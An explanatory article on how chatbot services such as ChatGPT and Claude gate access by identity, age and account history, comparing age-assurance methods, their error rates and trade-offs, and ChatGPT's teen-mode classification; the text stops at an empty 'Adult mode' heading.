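# Tying chatbot access to user identity, age and account history

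## What does it mean to tie chatbot access to identity, age or account history?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on their companies' servers, and most people use them through an account. This lets a company grant, limit or withdraw functions according to what it knows about an account, which is called account-based gating. By December 2026, OpenAI was sorting ChatGPT users into adults and under-18s, Anthropic was closing Claude accounts that seemed to belong to minors, and both companies were asking some people for a government ID, a selfie or both.

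A company can separately check who a user is, whether they are old enough, and how their account has been used, but discussions of these measures often conflate the three.

### Three separate questions

Identity verification establishes who holds an account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a typical version. The user presents a physical government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, to Persona, a company that specialises in such checks. Anthropic asks for this when someone wants to use certain capabilities, or during what it calls routine integrity checks, and gives preventing abuse as one of its reasons.

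A service can establish a user's age without learning who the user is. A Claude user whom Anthropic suspects of being under 18 can take a selfie for Yoti, another verification company, whose software estimates an age from the face. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. If the user passes, it learns that they are an adult without receiving a name, birth date or photograph. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Age assurance systems* (2025), the international standard for such systems, states that age is an attribute of identity, but that establishing someone's age does not necessarily require establishing who they are.

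Using account history requires no cooperation from the user. The service already records when the account opened, how heavily its owner uses it, what they pay and whether they have broken the rules, even if the name on the account is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long paper on preventing AI misuse and accidents, treats vetting a user's identity and detecting abrupt changes in account activity as separate signals. Passing an identity check does not show how someone will use the service, and Anthropic warns that it may still ban verified users, for instance for repeated violations of its usage policy.

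Identity, age and account history overlap. A passport shows a date of birth, so checking a user's identity document usually establishes their age too, although an age check need not establish identity. Account history can also hint at age, and some companies use it that way. But a company that needs only one of the three can often get it without the others, so a user told only that a service "verifies" people cannot tell how much information they will have to give up.

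### From evidence to decision

Terms for age checks are used less consistently than terms for identity. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children. The term "age verification" appeared in 63 of them, with meanings that included inspecting a document, estimating age from a face, accepting a birth date that the user typed in, and simply having a rule that under-18s may not enter. The umbrella term is "age assurance", which means any process for establishing a person's age or whether they are above an age limit.

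Ma and colleagues compare such processes by breaking each one into four parts. The first is the evidence, which the user supplies or the service observes. The second is the software, person or institution that evaluates it. The third is the resulting claim about age, such as "17", "between 13 and 15" or "over 18". The fourth is the service's decision based on that claim. Different parties may handle different parts. For example, a verification company may check a user's document, and the chatbot company may act on the result without seeing the document.

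Suppose a 22-year-old opened a ChatGPT account last month, gave her true date of birth, and spends her afternoons asking about secondary-school chemistry because she tutors. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the evidence the company may consider: the general topics of her conversations, the times of day she uses the service, how and when she uses the account, and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's prediction system evaluates this evidence and produces the claim that the account may belong to someone under 18, which can override the birth date she gave at sign-up. The decision is to move her account into ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version. Her account stays open, but the chatbot will no longer take part in romantic or violent roleplay, and it handles graphic violence and dieting more cautiously.

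The tutor also receives an email and a prompt to prove her age. If she accepts, Persona checks whether she is 18 or over using a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate, but not the images. If she passes, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on her account. OpenAI calls this step verification, but where Persona asks only for a selfie, it is age estimation, which means working out an age from a physical sign. Whether ChatGPT's age check works therefore depends on which check is meant. The tutor's chemistry lessons can mislead the prediction system but have no effect on the selfie check.

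The scheme's most useful lesson is that a service cannot tell from the claim "over 18" whether it came from a ticked box or a passport. Of the 251 processes that Ma and colleagues traced, only 159 had all four parts specified, and researchers most often left out the decision. Much of the literature measures how well a tool guesses an age without specifying what the service then does. Ma and colleagues conclude that designers should fix the decision first, then the claim it requires, then the evidence to accept, and choose the tool last. This is sound advice for a shop with one product, but it is harder to follow for a chatbot, where a single claim of "under 18" feeds decisions about roleplay, advertising, parental controls and more.

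### Two purposes and two kinds of error

Companies restrict chatbot access for two purposes that call for different evidence. The first is to protect minors from harm the chatbot might cause them, so age is the obvious thing to ask about. The second is to stop people from using the chatbot to harm others, and a birth date helps little with that.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the misuse problem with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could ask it in the same words. A filter that checks only the words must allow both or block both, and users can easily make up any explanation they add in the chat. The paper therefore proposes refusing such questions by default and answering users who hold a credential, such as a biosafety certificate. OpenAI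 runs a similar scheme for cybersecurity, a trusted access programme called Daybreak, which gives vetted people or organisations capabilities withheld from ordinary accounts. Measures to prevent misuse and measures to protect minors sometimes overlap. Individuals must be 18 to join Daybreak, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons even when they show no sign of violent intent.

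Any such gate can make two kinds of error. It can accept someone who is ineligible, such as a minor whom the system classes as an adult (a false acceptance), or reject someone who is eligible, such as the chemistry tutor (a false rejection).

The harm from these errors depends on the purpose of the check. When the aim is to protect minors, a false acceptance gives a child the adult product. The two versions can differ sharply. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that the model should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in fiction (Altman, 2025). A false rejection restricts an adult, who may have to submit a selfie to regain full access. When the aim is to prevent misuse, a false acceptance may harm people who never used the chatbot. A gate that stops 95 of 100 children protects those 95,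 but when a gate stops 95 of 100 people seeking help with a biological weapon, one of the remaining five may be enough to cause the harm. A false rejection here can block a virologist or a security analyst whose work is itself protective.

Unless the evidence separates minors from adults perfectly, any threshold for restricting users will restrict some adults, miss some minors, or both. Suppose a service scores ten users from 0 to 100, with higher scores for users more likely to be minors, and restricts everyone above a threshold. The four minors score 90, 80, 60 and 40, and the six adults score 70, 50, 30, 20, 10 and 5.

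| Threshold | Minors who get the adult version (false acceptances) | Adults who get restricted (false rejections) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 55 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 35 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

The adult who scored 70 looks more like a minor than two of the actual minors do, and only better evidence, not a different threshold, could change that. The trade-off also gets worse as adults outnumber minors. With the same error rates among 1,000 minors and 20,000 adults, lowering the threshold from 55 to 35 would protect 250 more minors and restrict about 3,300 more adults.

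The same trade-off appears in experiments. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that judges from a conversation alone whether the speaker is a minor. They tested it on 1,665 synthetic Chinese dialogues, half of them representing minors. When they removed the component that supplies background and comparison cases, the system caught about 15 more minors but misjudged about 66 more adults as minors.

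OpenAI has chosen to accept more false rejections of adults in order to have fewer false acceptances of minors. Altman wrote that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience when in doubt about a user's age, and OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* kept that rule when the system launched.

### What happens after a failed check

Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on what the service does to the people it rejects. The harshest immediate response is to refuse them access. In some US states, app stores now send apps an age signal, which gives the age bracket of the phone's user. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that someone whose store account shows them as under 18 cannot create a Claude account in the mobile app or sign in to an existing one. Anthropic cannot correct a mistake in the signal, so the user has to take it up with Apple or Google.

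A gentler option is to give users a restricted version of the chatbot. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users in the teen version automatically. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version drops romantic language and any implication that the chatbot has feelings.

A service may also ask users to prove their age. On ChatGPT this is usually optional, and someone who ignores the request stays on the teen version. On Claude, Anthropic disables a suspected minor's account and reinstates it if the person passes Yoti's age check.

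Sometimes the user loses a single capability and keeps the rest. OpenAI now requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who do not comply keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of model access. The most severe restriction is a ban, which Anthropic may impose for repeated violations and which the user can appeal. Wybitul describes a milder option for borderline cases, in which the system answers the question but logs the exchange more closely for review.

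A company that closes accounts has reason to wait for stronger evidence than a company that switches them to a milder mode. If both services misclassify the chemistry tutor on the same weak evidence, she loses some roleplay on ChatGPT but her whole account on Claude, at least until she passes Yoti's check.

### What is different about chatbots

Shops, betting sites and pornography sites have checked ages for years, but chatbots differ from them mainly in that the conversation itself is evidence of the user's age. People mention exams, parents, shifts at work and rent without meaning to state their age, and Zhang and colleagues designed their system for services that have only the conversation to go on. These cues can be hard to read because a mother may describe her daughter's timetable, or an adult may recall being bullied at school, so the system has to work out whom each detail concerns.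 When Zhang and colleagues gave 40 deliberately hard dialogues to 50 adult readers, the readers were right less than three-quarters of the time. They also argue that one mention of school should not trigger an age inference, and that nobody should take a high-stakes automated action on the result alone. Using conversations this way is also awkward because they are so personal. Altman called a chatbot account perhaps "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have", and OpenAI now uses the same conversations to help guess the user's age.

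A chatbot also serves very different needs in one product. An off-licence that turns away a 15-year-old withholds little besides alcohol, but a chatbot that does the same withholds explanations of quadratic equations as well as flirtatious conversation. This is the main argument for offering children a restricted version instead of refusing them access. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about social media, where blocking children outright may infringe their rights to information, education and expression. The difficulty with a restricted version is that the company must classify the content of each reply as well as the user.

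*Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) notes that OpenAI's system moves registered users it detects as under 18 into teen accounts. A visitor who has not signed in has no account for the system to classify. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for download, so someone with a good enough computer can run one at home, where no company can ask for their age or identity.

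### From the tick-box to active checks

For most of the web's history, services usually checked age by self-declaration, accepting whatever age the user stated. Many did less. BSI, the British standards body, cites OECD research that found only two of 50 online services aimed at children systematically assured age when someone created an account. Regulators began to reject self-declaration for pornography first. Lueks and colleagues note that ticking "I am over 18" is not enough under the UK's Online Safety Act. Chatbot companies followed in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025) reported the company's plan for age prediction that September, at a time of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, dates the start of the rollout to 20 January 2026, and the separate teen version followed on 18 August. According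 to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag suspected minors and deactivate their accounts. People who sign up for Claude still confirm that they are 18 or over, but Anthropic no longer treats that answer as final.

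## How can a service find out a user's age, and how accurate is each method?

Most sign-ups still begin with a typed birth date or a ticked box. A service can get better evidence from an identity document, the user's face, the records it already holds, the user's phone, or a parent. Published data on error rates is good for methods that use the face but limited for the others, so any comparison of accuracy across all six methods rests partly on judgement.

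| Method | What the check collects | Who evaluates it | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A typed birth date or a tick | Nobody | An unchecked claim |
| Document with selfie | An image or chip data from an ID, and a live picture of the face | Usually a verification company | Anything from a bare pass to a full birth date |
| Facial age estimation | A face image or short video | Software, usually a verification company's | An estimated age, or a pass or fail |
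| Age inference | Nothing new from the user | Usually the service itself | A probable age group |
| Device or app-store signal | An age entered or checked once on the device | The maker of the operating system or app store | An age bracket |
| Parent vouching | A parent's settings or approval | The parent | An age bracket, an approval, or nothing |

### Typed dates and documents

Self-declaration, in which users state their own age, is only as accurate as users are honest, and those it is meant to stop have the most reason to lie. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) lists the alternatives that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, named in January 2025 as capable of being "highly effective": photo-ID matching, facial age estimation, bank and credit card checks, mobile operator checks, digital identity services and age estimation based on an email address.

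In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, or holds it against a phone that reads the chip inside. Lueks and colleagues consider the chip better evidence because it gives stronger guarantees that the data are correct. The user then takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares the face with the portrait on the document. This is face recognition, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, whereas age estimation needs only one picture.

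Some checks use an organisation that has already seen the user's identity document. The user logs in to a bank, a mobile operator or a government service, which looks up the date of birth and passes on the answer. The organisation may learn which site the user is trying to enter.

Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance from both kinds of check as high because each is based on a reliable official record. That argument is sound for the birth date but weaker for the whole check, for which they give no error rates. A genuine passport establishes its holder's age, but a face match is needed to confirm that the person at the camera is the holder, and that match can be wrong.

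### Estimating age from a face

Rijo divides facial estimation into four stages. First, software finds the face in the image. A liveness check then looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photograph or a replayed video. Next, a neural network trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age as a number, such as 22.4. Finally, a rule compares that number with a threshold and either admits the user or sends them to another check. The method does not require anyone to keep the picture.

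The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the most informative test of the third stage. Developers anywhere can submit software, at most once every four months, and NIST runs it on its own servers against about eleven million official photographs labelled with each person's recorded age. The photographs come from Mexican visa applications, US arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported on six algorithms in the first round. By the August 2025 update, the tables covered 33 algorithms from 20 developers, including Yoti, which checks ages for Anthropic. Persona, which does the same for OpenAI, does not appear under its own name.

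The accuracy of age estimates from photographs is usually reported as mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age, regardless of whether the estimate was too high or too low. On the same visa photographs, the best algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years in 2014 and 3.1 years in 2024. On about 112,000 immigration-office photographs of 18-to-24-year-olds, the 33 algorithms had mean absolute errors ranging from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

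Mean absolute error is a poor guide to accuracy near an age limit. It ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low, which decides the outcome. An estimate three years too high would let a 17-year-old past a limit of 18, while one three years too low would not. The average also hides how the errors are spread. An estimator that is off by two years for everyone has the same mean absolute error as one that is exact for four people in five and off by ten years for the fifth, but only the second could mistake a 15-year-old for a 25-year-old. Hanaoka and colleagues make the same point and conclude that the measure does not suit checks against an age limit.

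### Why the threshold is often 25 when the limit is 18

Services deal with this error by setting a threshold, called the challenge age, well above the legal limit. Anyone whose estimated age is below it has to prove their age another way. Rijo describes a challenge age of 25 as standard for a limit of 18.

Suppose, for illustration, that age estimates follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on a person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years, so that about two-thirds of them fall within three years of the truth. The share of people of a given age who pass is then the share of the curve above the threshold. For 17-year-olds, a threshold of 18 is a third of a standard deviation above the centre, so 37% of them pass. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

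| True age | Passes with a threshold of 18 | Passes with a threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 21 | 84% | 9% |
| 25 | 99% | 50% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 95% |

When the threshold is set at the legal age limit, the check admits more than a third of 17-year-olds and refuses 16% of 21-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 25 keeps out almost all 17-year-olds but also refuses 91% of 21-year-olds, who must then show a document.

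### What the tests found with a buffer in place

A bell curve with a standard deviation of three years has a mean absolute error of about 2.4 years, close to that of the better algorithms, but it understates how often they make large overestimates. In the August 2025 tables of Hanaoka and colleagues, the best algorithm put 1.9% of 17-year-olds at 25 or over, about five times the share in the example. Part of the gap arises because people recorded as 17 are on average seventeen and a half, but allowing for that raises the bell curve's figure only to 0.6%. The rest must come from overestimates that are larger or more common than a bell curve allows.

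Some people consistently look older than they are to age-estimation software. The six original algorithms all overestimated the age of the artist Noah Kalina in 1,991 daily self-portraits, typically by about five years. Their estimates also varied from day to day, although he uses a very consistent pose. In a one-minute video of another man, the estimates changed when he talked, smiled or frowned. Taking several selfies might average out this variation, but it would not correct the error for a teenager whose age the software always estimates as 26.

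The next table covers five algorithms from the same update, all tested on immigration-office photographs. The average in the last column weights every year of age from 18 to 71 equally.

| Developer (version) | Mean absolute error, ages 18–24 | 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or over | Adults estimated under 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 2.6 years | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| Innovatrics (001) | 2.3 years | 4.8% | 12.1% |
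| Yoti (003) | 3.3 years | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Neurotechnology (001) | 3.2 years | 16.9% | 14.0% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 5.9 years | 52.2% | 4.8% |

Mean absolute error is a poor basis for choosing between Yoti and Neurotechnology. Neurotechnology's is slightly lower, but its algorithm lets through two and a half times as many 17-year-olds as Yoti's and also inconveniences more adults.

The last column is misleading for chatbots, because a service with many users in their early twenties would challenge a far larger share of its adults than the averages suggest. Seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 (13%) are below 25, so an average of 12% or 14% mostly means that the check stops nearly everyone from 18 to 24 and hardly anyone over 35. Idemia's algorithm, for example, estimated that about 90% of 20-year-olds were under 25.

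False acceptances also rise steeply with age. Yoti's algorithm put 1.0% of 14-year-olds at 25 or over, against 6.7% of 17-year-olds, so a test that includes more younger children will produce a better figure. Lueks and colleagues cite Yoti's claim of 99% accuracy for ages 13 to 17 in laboratory conditions. NIST's figures for Yoti average about 97% across ages 14 to 17, and the figure for 17-year-olds alone is 93%. The mix of ages could account for much of the gap, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

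Results have improved quickly since 2024, when the best of the original six algorithms put 4.7% of 17-year-olds at 25 or over. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the lowest rate as of 15 May 2026 as 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, from the developer Dermalog. The figure appears to be for 17-year-olds, since it fits that column of the earlier tables. If so, the best result has barely changed in a year, although Dermalog's previous entry had a rate of 15%. NIST updated its results again in July, and Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the rankings change with the age mix, demographic group, image resolution and threshold.

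It is uncertain how well these results apply to a chatbot user's selfie. NIST's tests use official still photographs, and they don't cover attempts at deception or sessions in which a person can look at the camera again. Picture quality matters a good deal. Yoti's mean absolute error was 2.4 years on police mugshots and 4.3 years on webcam pictures from border posts. Errors also differ greatly between the sexes and between regions of birth, which the averages don't show.

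Telling teenagers of different ages apart is harder still. The software is most accurate with the very young. On Mexican visa photographs, the best algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. But rules for teenagers set age limits only two or three years apart. Lueks and colleagues report that in NIST's 2024 results, no algorithm estimated the ages of more than 35% of 13-year-olds to within a year. According to Rijo, Ofcom believes that current techniques separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

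### Inferring age from what a service already knows

Age inference, the method behind OpenAI's age prediction, uses records the service already holds and requires nothing from the user. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, whose main report appeared in August 2025, defined the method more broadly. According to Lueks and colleagues, the trial also counted inferences that combine a platform's own data with outside records such as electoral enrolment, school year or the history of an email address.

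An electoral roll entry is almost as strong evidence of age as a document, but a user's behaviour is much weaker evidence. Lueks and colleagues conclude from the Australian trial that behaviour will often not be enough to distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. They found no clear data on how well age inference works overall, and they rate the assurance it gives as low, or at best low to medium.

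Age inference has two advantages over a single check. It runs continuously, so it can detect when a child starts using an account that an adult opened, and an older friend cannot easily fake months of account history in one sitting. New accounts have no history to infer from, so someone who keeps opening them may never give the system enough data to estimate their age.

### Signals from a device and the word of a parent

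App stores can send services a signal of a user's age. The phone's owner enters a birth date or passes a check once, and the operating system or app store stores the result and passes the age bracket to each app. Lueks and colleagues like this arrangement because services can adopt it easily and because, if the check runs on the phone, no new company sees the owner's face or passport. However, the service has to trust the signal because it can't tell whether the signal is right.

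The age bracket a phone sends is only as accurate as the information behind it. If the phone read a passport chip, the bracket is about as reliable as a passport. If the owner typed a date while setting up the phone, the bracket is just a self-declaration passed on by the phone. Digital wallets partly solve this problem. An issuer such as a bank or a government checks the holder's age once and signs a credential, which the wallet then uses to prove that the holder is old enough. A tampered phone could send a false bracket, but it could not forge the issuer's signature.

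A parent can vouch for a child by setting up the child's device, entering an age or choosing restrictions, and sometimes by approving requests one at a time. Parents nearly always know their child's age. Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance as high if the parent sets up the controls properly, but they cite a Family Online Safety Institute survey in which only about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's smartphones. Getting a parent's consent is also hard for a website, which has to identify the child, find out who the legal guardians are and confirm that one of them is answering. In many countries, few official documents record who is whose parent.

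### Why services chain methods

No single method is cheap, accurate and available to everyone, so services use them in sequence. They apply an easy check to all users and ask for a document only when that check leaves a user's age in doubt. Users who look well over 25 never have to show one.

The effect on errors depends on how the checks are combined. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that everyone in the bell-curve example with an estimate under 25 goes on to a document check, that 2% of the minors who reach it get through, and that 90% of the adults who reach it have a usable document to hand. About 2.4% of 17-year-olds then get in, 0.4% through the face check and the rest through the document check. Among 21-year-olds, 91% get in. The document check lets in most of the young adults whom the face check refused, but it also adds its own false acceptances. Since a minor needs to pass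 only one check, the combination can't be stricter than its most lenient check.

When a user must pass several checks, each added check keeps out more minors but also more adults. For example, a document check with a selfie requires both the document and the face to satisfy the verifier. People therefore can't tell much from a service's claim to have "multiple layers" of age checks unless it explains whether passing one layer is enough to get in.

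### What the standards specify

Two standards define common terms for these methods. Ma and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 27566-1 as a framework built around an eligibility decision, with separate roles for the policymaker who sets the requirement, the provider who produces the result and the party that relies on it. When a ChatGPT user takes a selfie, for instance, Persona is the provider and OpenAI is the relying party. Later parts of the ISO/IEC series cover system architecture and benchmarking. IEEE 2089.1 places methods on a single scale of assurance that starts with an age the user only asserts.

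Ma and colleagues object that neither standard traces a single decision from the evidence to its consequence. The buffer calculation suggests another problem with any scale that ranks whole methods. The same estimator admits 37% of 17-year-olds at one threshold and 0.4% at another, so a scale can't rank facial age estimation unless the threshold is specified.

NIST sets no minimum accuracy because applications differ, but firm limits are appearing elsewhere. CaraComp's *Facial Age Estimation* (2026), a vendor's article that relays reporting by Biometric Update, describes a settlement under which Meta's third-party age checks may wrongly pass no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. An independent tester must certify the rates, with a review every year. Seventeen of the 33 algorithms in NIST's August 2025 tables would stay under those limits at every age from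 14 to 17 if the threshold were 25 and the photos were as good as an immigration office's. The bell-curve estimator with a threshold of 18 would far exceed them.

### Which methods to prefer

Lueks and colleagues rank the methods in an order that differs from the order of accuracy. They put parental controls on the child's own device first. Second are checks that run on the device, either estimating age from a face or reading an identity document, and send the service only a yes or no. Digital wallets with strong privacy guarantees are third. Lueks and colleagues advise against having an outside company check the user online at the moment of access, as is now common among chatbots, because that company usually learns which service the person is visiting. They make an exception for services that infer age from their own data.

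They argue that every method can be circumvented, and that a teenager can get around an intrusive check about as easily as a light one, by using a VPN (software that makes a device appear to be in another country) or asking an adult for help. Stricter checks therefore add little protection, while everybody bears the loss of privacy and the risk of exclusion. For this reason, they prefer a slightly less reliable method with far fewer side effects. They make an exception where criminal law forbids giving minors certain material, such as pornography, because the service then needs some proof that a check took place. In those cases, a wallet is the least they would accept. They also concede that relying on devices gives more power to Apple and Google.

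The ranking's weak point is its assumption that all checks are equally easy to get round. A VPN gets users round a check that applies only in certain countries, but not one that a company applies everywhere. The assurance ratings behind the ranking are also mostly judgements. Measured errors are given only for estimating age from faces, and those figures date from 2024.

Parental controls that only block an app also do little for a chatbot company that offers teenagers a restricted version, because the company needs to know the user's age group. By Lueks and colleagues' reasoning, the best source for this would be the user's device.

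## How do chatbot companies separate adults from minors?

OpenAI asks new users of ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, how old they are, then uses age prediction to find minors who gave a false answer. It does not take users' ages from their phones. Other companies combine the same few methods differently, and they disagree about what to do with a user who seems to be a minor.

### How ChatGPT classifies an account

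OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that new users who give an age from 13 to 17 go straight into the restricted version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's terms exclude anyone younger than 13. Users who say they are 18 or over can start in the adult version, and age prediction is meant to find the minors among them.

The chemistry tutor's case showed three of the signals: conversation topics, hours of use and the age of the account. When OpenAI launched the system in January 2026, it listed a fourth, the user's stated age, so a birth date entered at sign-up also counts as evidence. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of any signal in the launch post or in the help page it updated in November 2026. It also said it would keep refining the model as it learned which signals improved accuracy, so the system running in December may perform differently from the launch version.

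It is less clear what happens when the system is unsure. OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 version when in doubt, including when it had incomplete information about someone, according to its *Building towards age prediction* (2025), but the November help page leaves this rule out. Taken literally, the rule would put every new account in the teen version, because OpenAI has no record of a new user's habits.

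In practice, ChatGPT seems to accept a stated age of 19 at first and to apply its cautious default only once other evidence casts doubt on that age. Testers for Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for children, registered accounts with a stated age of 19 and got the adult version, according to Constantin's assessment from the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute.

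### What changes for an account classed as under 18

Constantin describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for particular accounts, rather than a separate model. Besides limits on roleplay, graphic violence and dieting, the November help page lists limits on viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour and on material that promotes extreme beauty standards or body shaming. The January list also included depictions of self-harm. Teenagers cannot switch off the setting that reduces sensitive content, and OpenAI promises on its help page that they will see no adverts.

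The August launch added rules that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it is conscious. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, also rules out first-person sexual or violent roleplay with minors, even when it is not graphic. Other changes concern schoolwork. In Study Mode the chatbot offers hints and questions in place of answers, and a teenager or parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in that mode. A parent who links an account can also block ChatGPT at set times and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

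All teenagers get the same treatment. Constantin's testers compared accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. This is crude for a five-year age range, but the system only has to tell whether a user is under 18, and it is hard to distinguish neighbouring teenage ages from behaviour.

### Moving between the two versions

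OpenAI updates its age predictions, so an account that has spent months in the adult version can be moved into the teen one. The owner can return to the adult version by proving their age to Persona, but OpenAI has narrowed its guarantee of this option since the launch. In January it promised that wrongly restricted users would always have a fast way to restore full access with a selfie. In November it guaranteed the check only to people whom an updated prediction had moved out of the adult version. Everyone else has to look in their settings to see whether their account offers it. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID. Some users may also get a separate notice that makes the check compulsory, possibly with a deadline.

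Where the option exists, adults can verify their age without waiting to be mistaken for minors, and OpenAI then stops predicting it. They give a selfie or an ID to the verification company Persona, which deletes it within a week. The only other option on the help page for people who don't want their habits analysed is to email OpenAI an objection, which may achieve nothing.

Accounts also move from the teen version to the adult one when a verified birth date shows that the user has turned 18, or when the system estimates that they have. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes this automatic move, which the company was still rolling out. The user and any linked parent get about a week's notice. OpenAI then switches off the teen protections and ends the parent's link.

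If the age estimate mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, only the user can correct it, by proving their age through Persona. A linked parent cannot do this for them, even though the parent knows the child's age. A 16-year-old who wants the adult version can therefore keep it by doing nothing.

### The 12% figure

The error rate that people cite for ChatGPT's age prediction comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the Journal's article, adding that the rate was this high "at times" and that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the 12% figure but omits "at times".

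Neither account explains how the 12% miss rate was measured. To calculate such a rate, OpenAI needs a group of accounts that it knows belong to minors. Minors who gave their true birth date are easy to find, but they are already in the teen version, and their stated age is one of the signals. The rate matters most for minors who claimed to be adults, and OpenAI has no easy way of knowing which accounts are theirs. If the 12% came from minors who gave their true age, the rate among those who lied is probably higher. The figure also came without the rate at which adults are classed as minors, which is needed to judge the system because one that classed everyone as a minor would have a miss rate of zero.

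No better figure has replaced it. One complaint in Constantin's autumn 2026 assessment is that OpenAI had published no data that would let outsiders check its claims for each safety feature.

The institute's own test is the closest thing to a later measurement. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. In more than 160 chats, during and outside school hours, they wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. The chatbot adjusted its replies to the stated age. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes one reply about how differently 13-year-olds develop. Yet OpenAI did not move any of the accounts to the teen version or ask for proof of age.

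This result is hard to reconcile with a 12% miss rate. If the testers used only three such accounts, and the system had a 12% chance of missing each one independently, it would miss all three about one time in 580. With five accounts, it would miss them all about one time in 40,000. The system must therefore have handled these accounts differently from the ones behind the Journal's figure.

One plausible reason is that the system uses patterns that build up over time, and a week may be too short for it. The testers were also imitating children, all from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, so signals other than the topics may have looked adult. Fowler, who works at the institute, replies that seven days is a long time for a child to go without the protections, which is a valid objection whatever the cause. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need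 to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age and teenagers who are logged out. The test results are discouraging for false ages and don't show how well detection works for logged-out teenagers.

### What the error rates would mean at ChatGPT's scale

If the Journal's figures are right, the system gives the adult version to 12% of 100 million minors, or 12 million a week, and correctly flags the other 88 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many adults it flags as minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some end up in the teen version. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users and the system flagged 5% of them, which is purely an assumption, 35 million of the 123 million flagged accounts, or about 28%, would belong to adults.

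The next table varies the assumed number of adults. The last column uses 900 million, which fits Constantin's count of over a billion weekly users in September if there were still 100 million minors.

| Share of adults wrongly flagged | Adults flagged, out of 700 million | Adults as a share of flagged accounts | The same share with 900 million adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 million | 7% | 9% |
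| 5% | 35 million | 28% | 34% |
| 10% | 70 million | 44% | 51% |

A single accuracy rate would hide most of this. In the 5% case with 700 million adults, the system misclassifies 47 million of its 800 million users, so OpenAI could truthfully call it 94% accurate. A system that classed everyone as an adult would protect no minors but would still be almost 88% accurate.

The 12 million figure is uncertain because minors who state their true age do not need age prediction. If half of minors do so and the 12% rate applies to the other 50 million, the system misses 6 million. If it instead misses 30% of the minors who lie, it misses 15 million. Either way, a 12% rate would exceed the limits in the settlement on Meta's third-party age checks, even the looser one for 16- and 17-year-olds, though those limits do not bind OpenAI.

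### Adult mode

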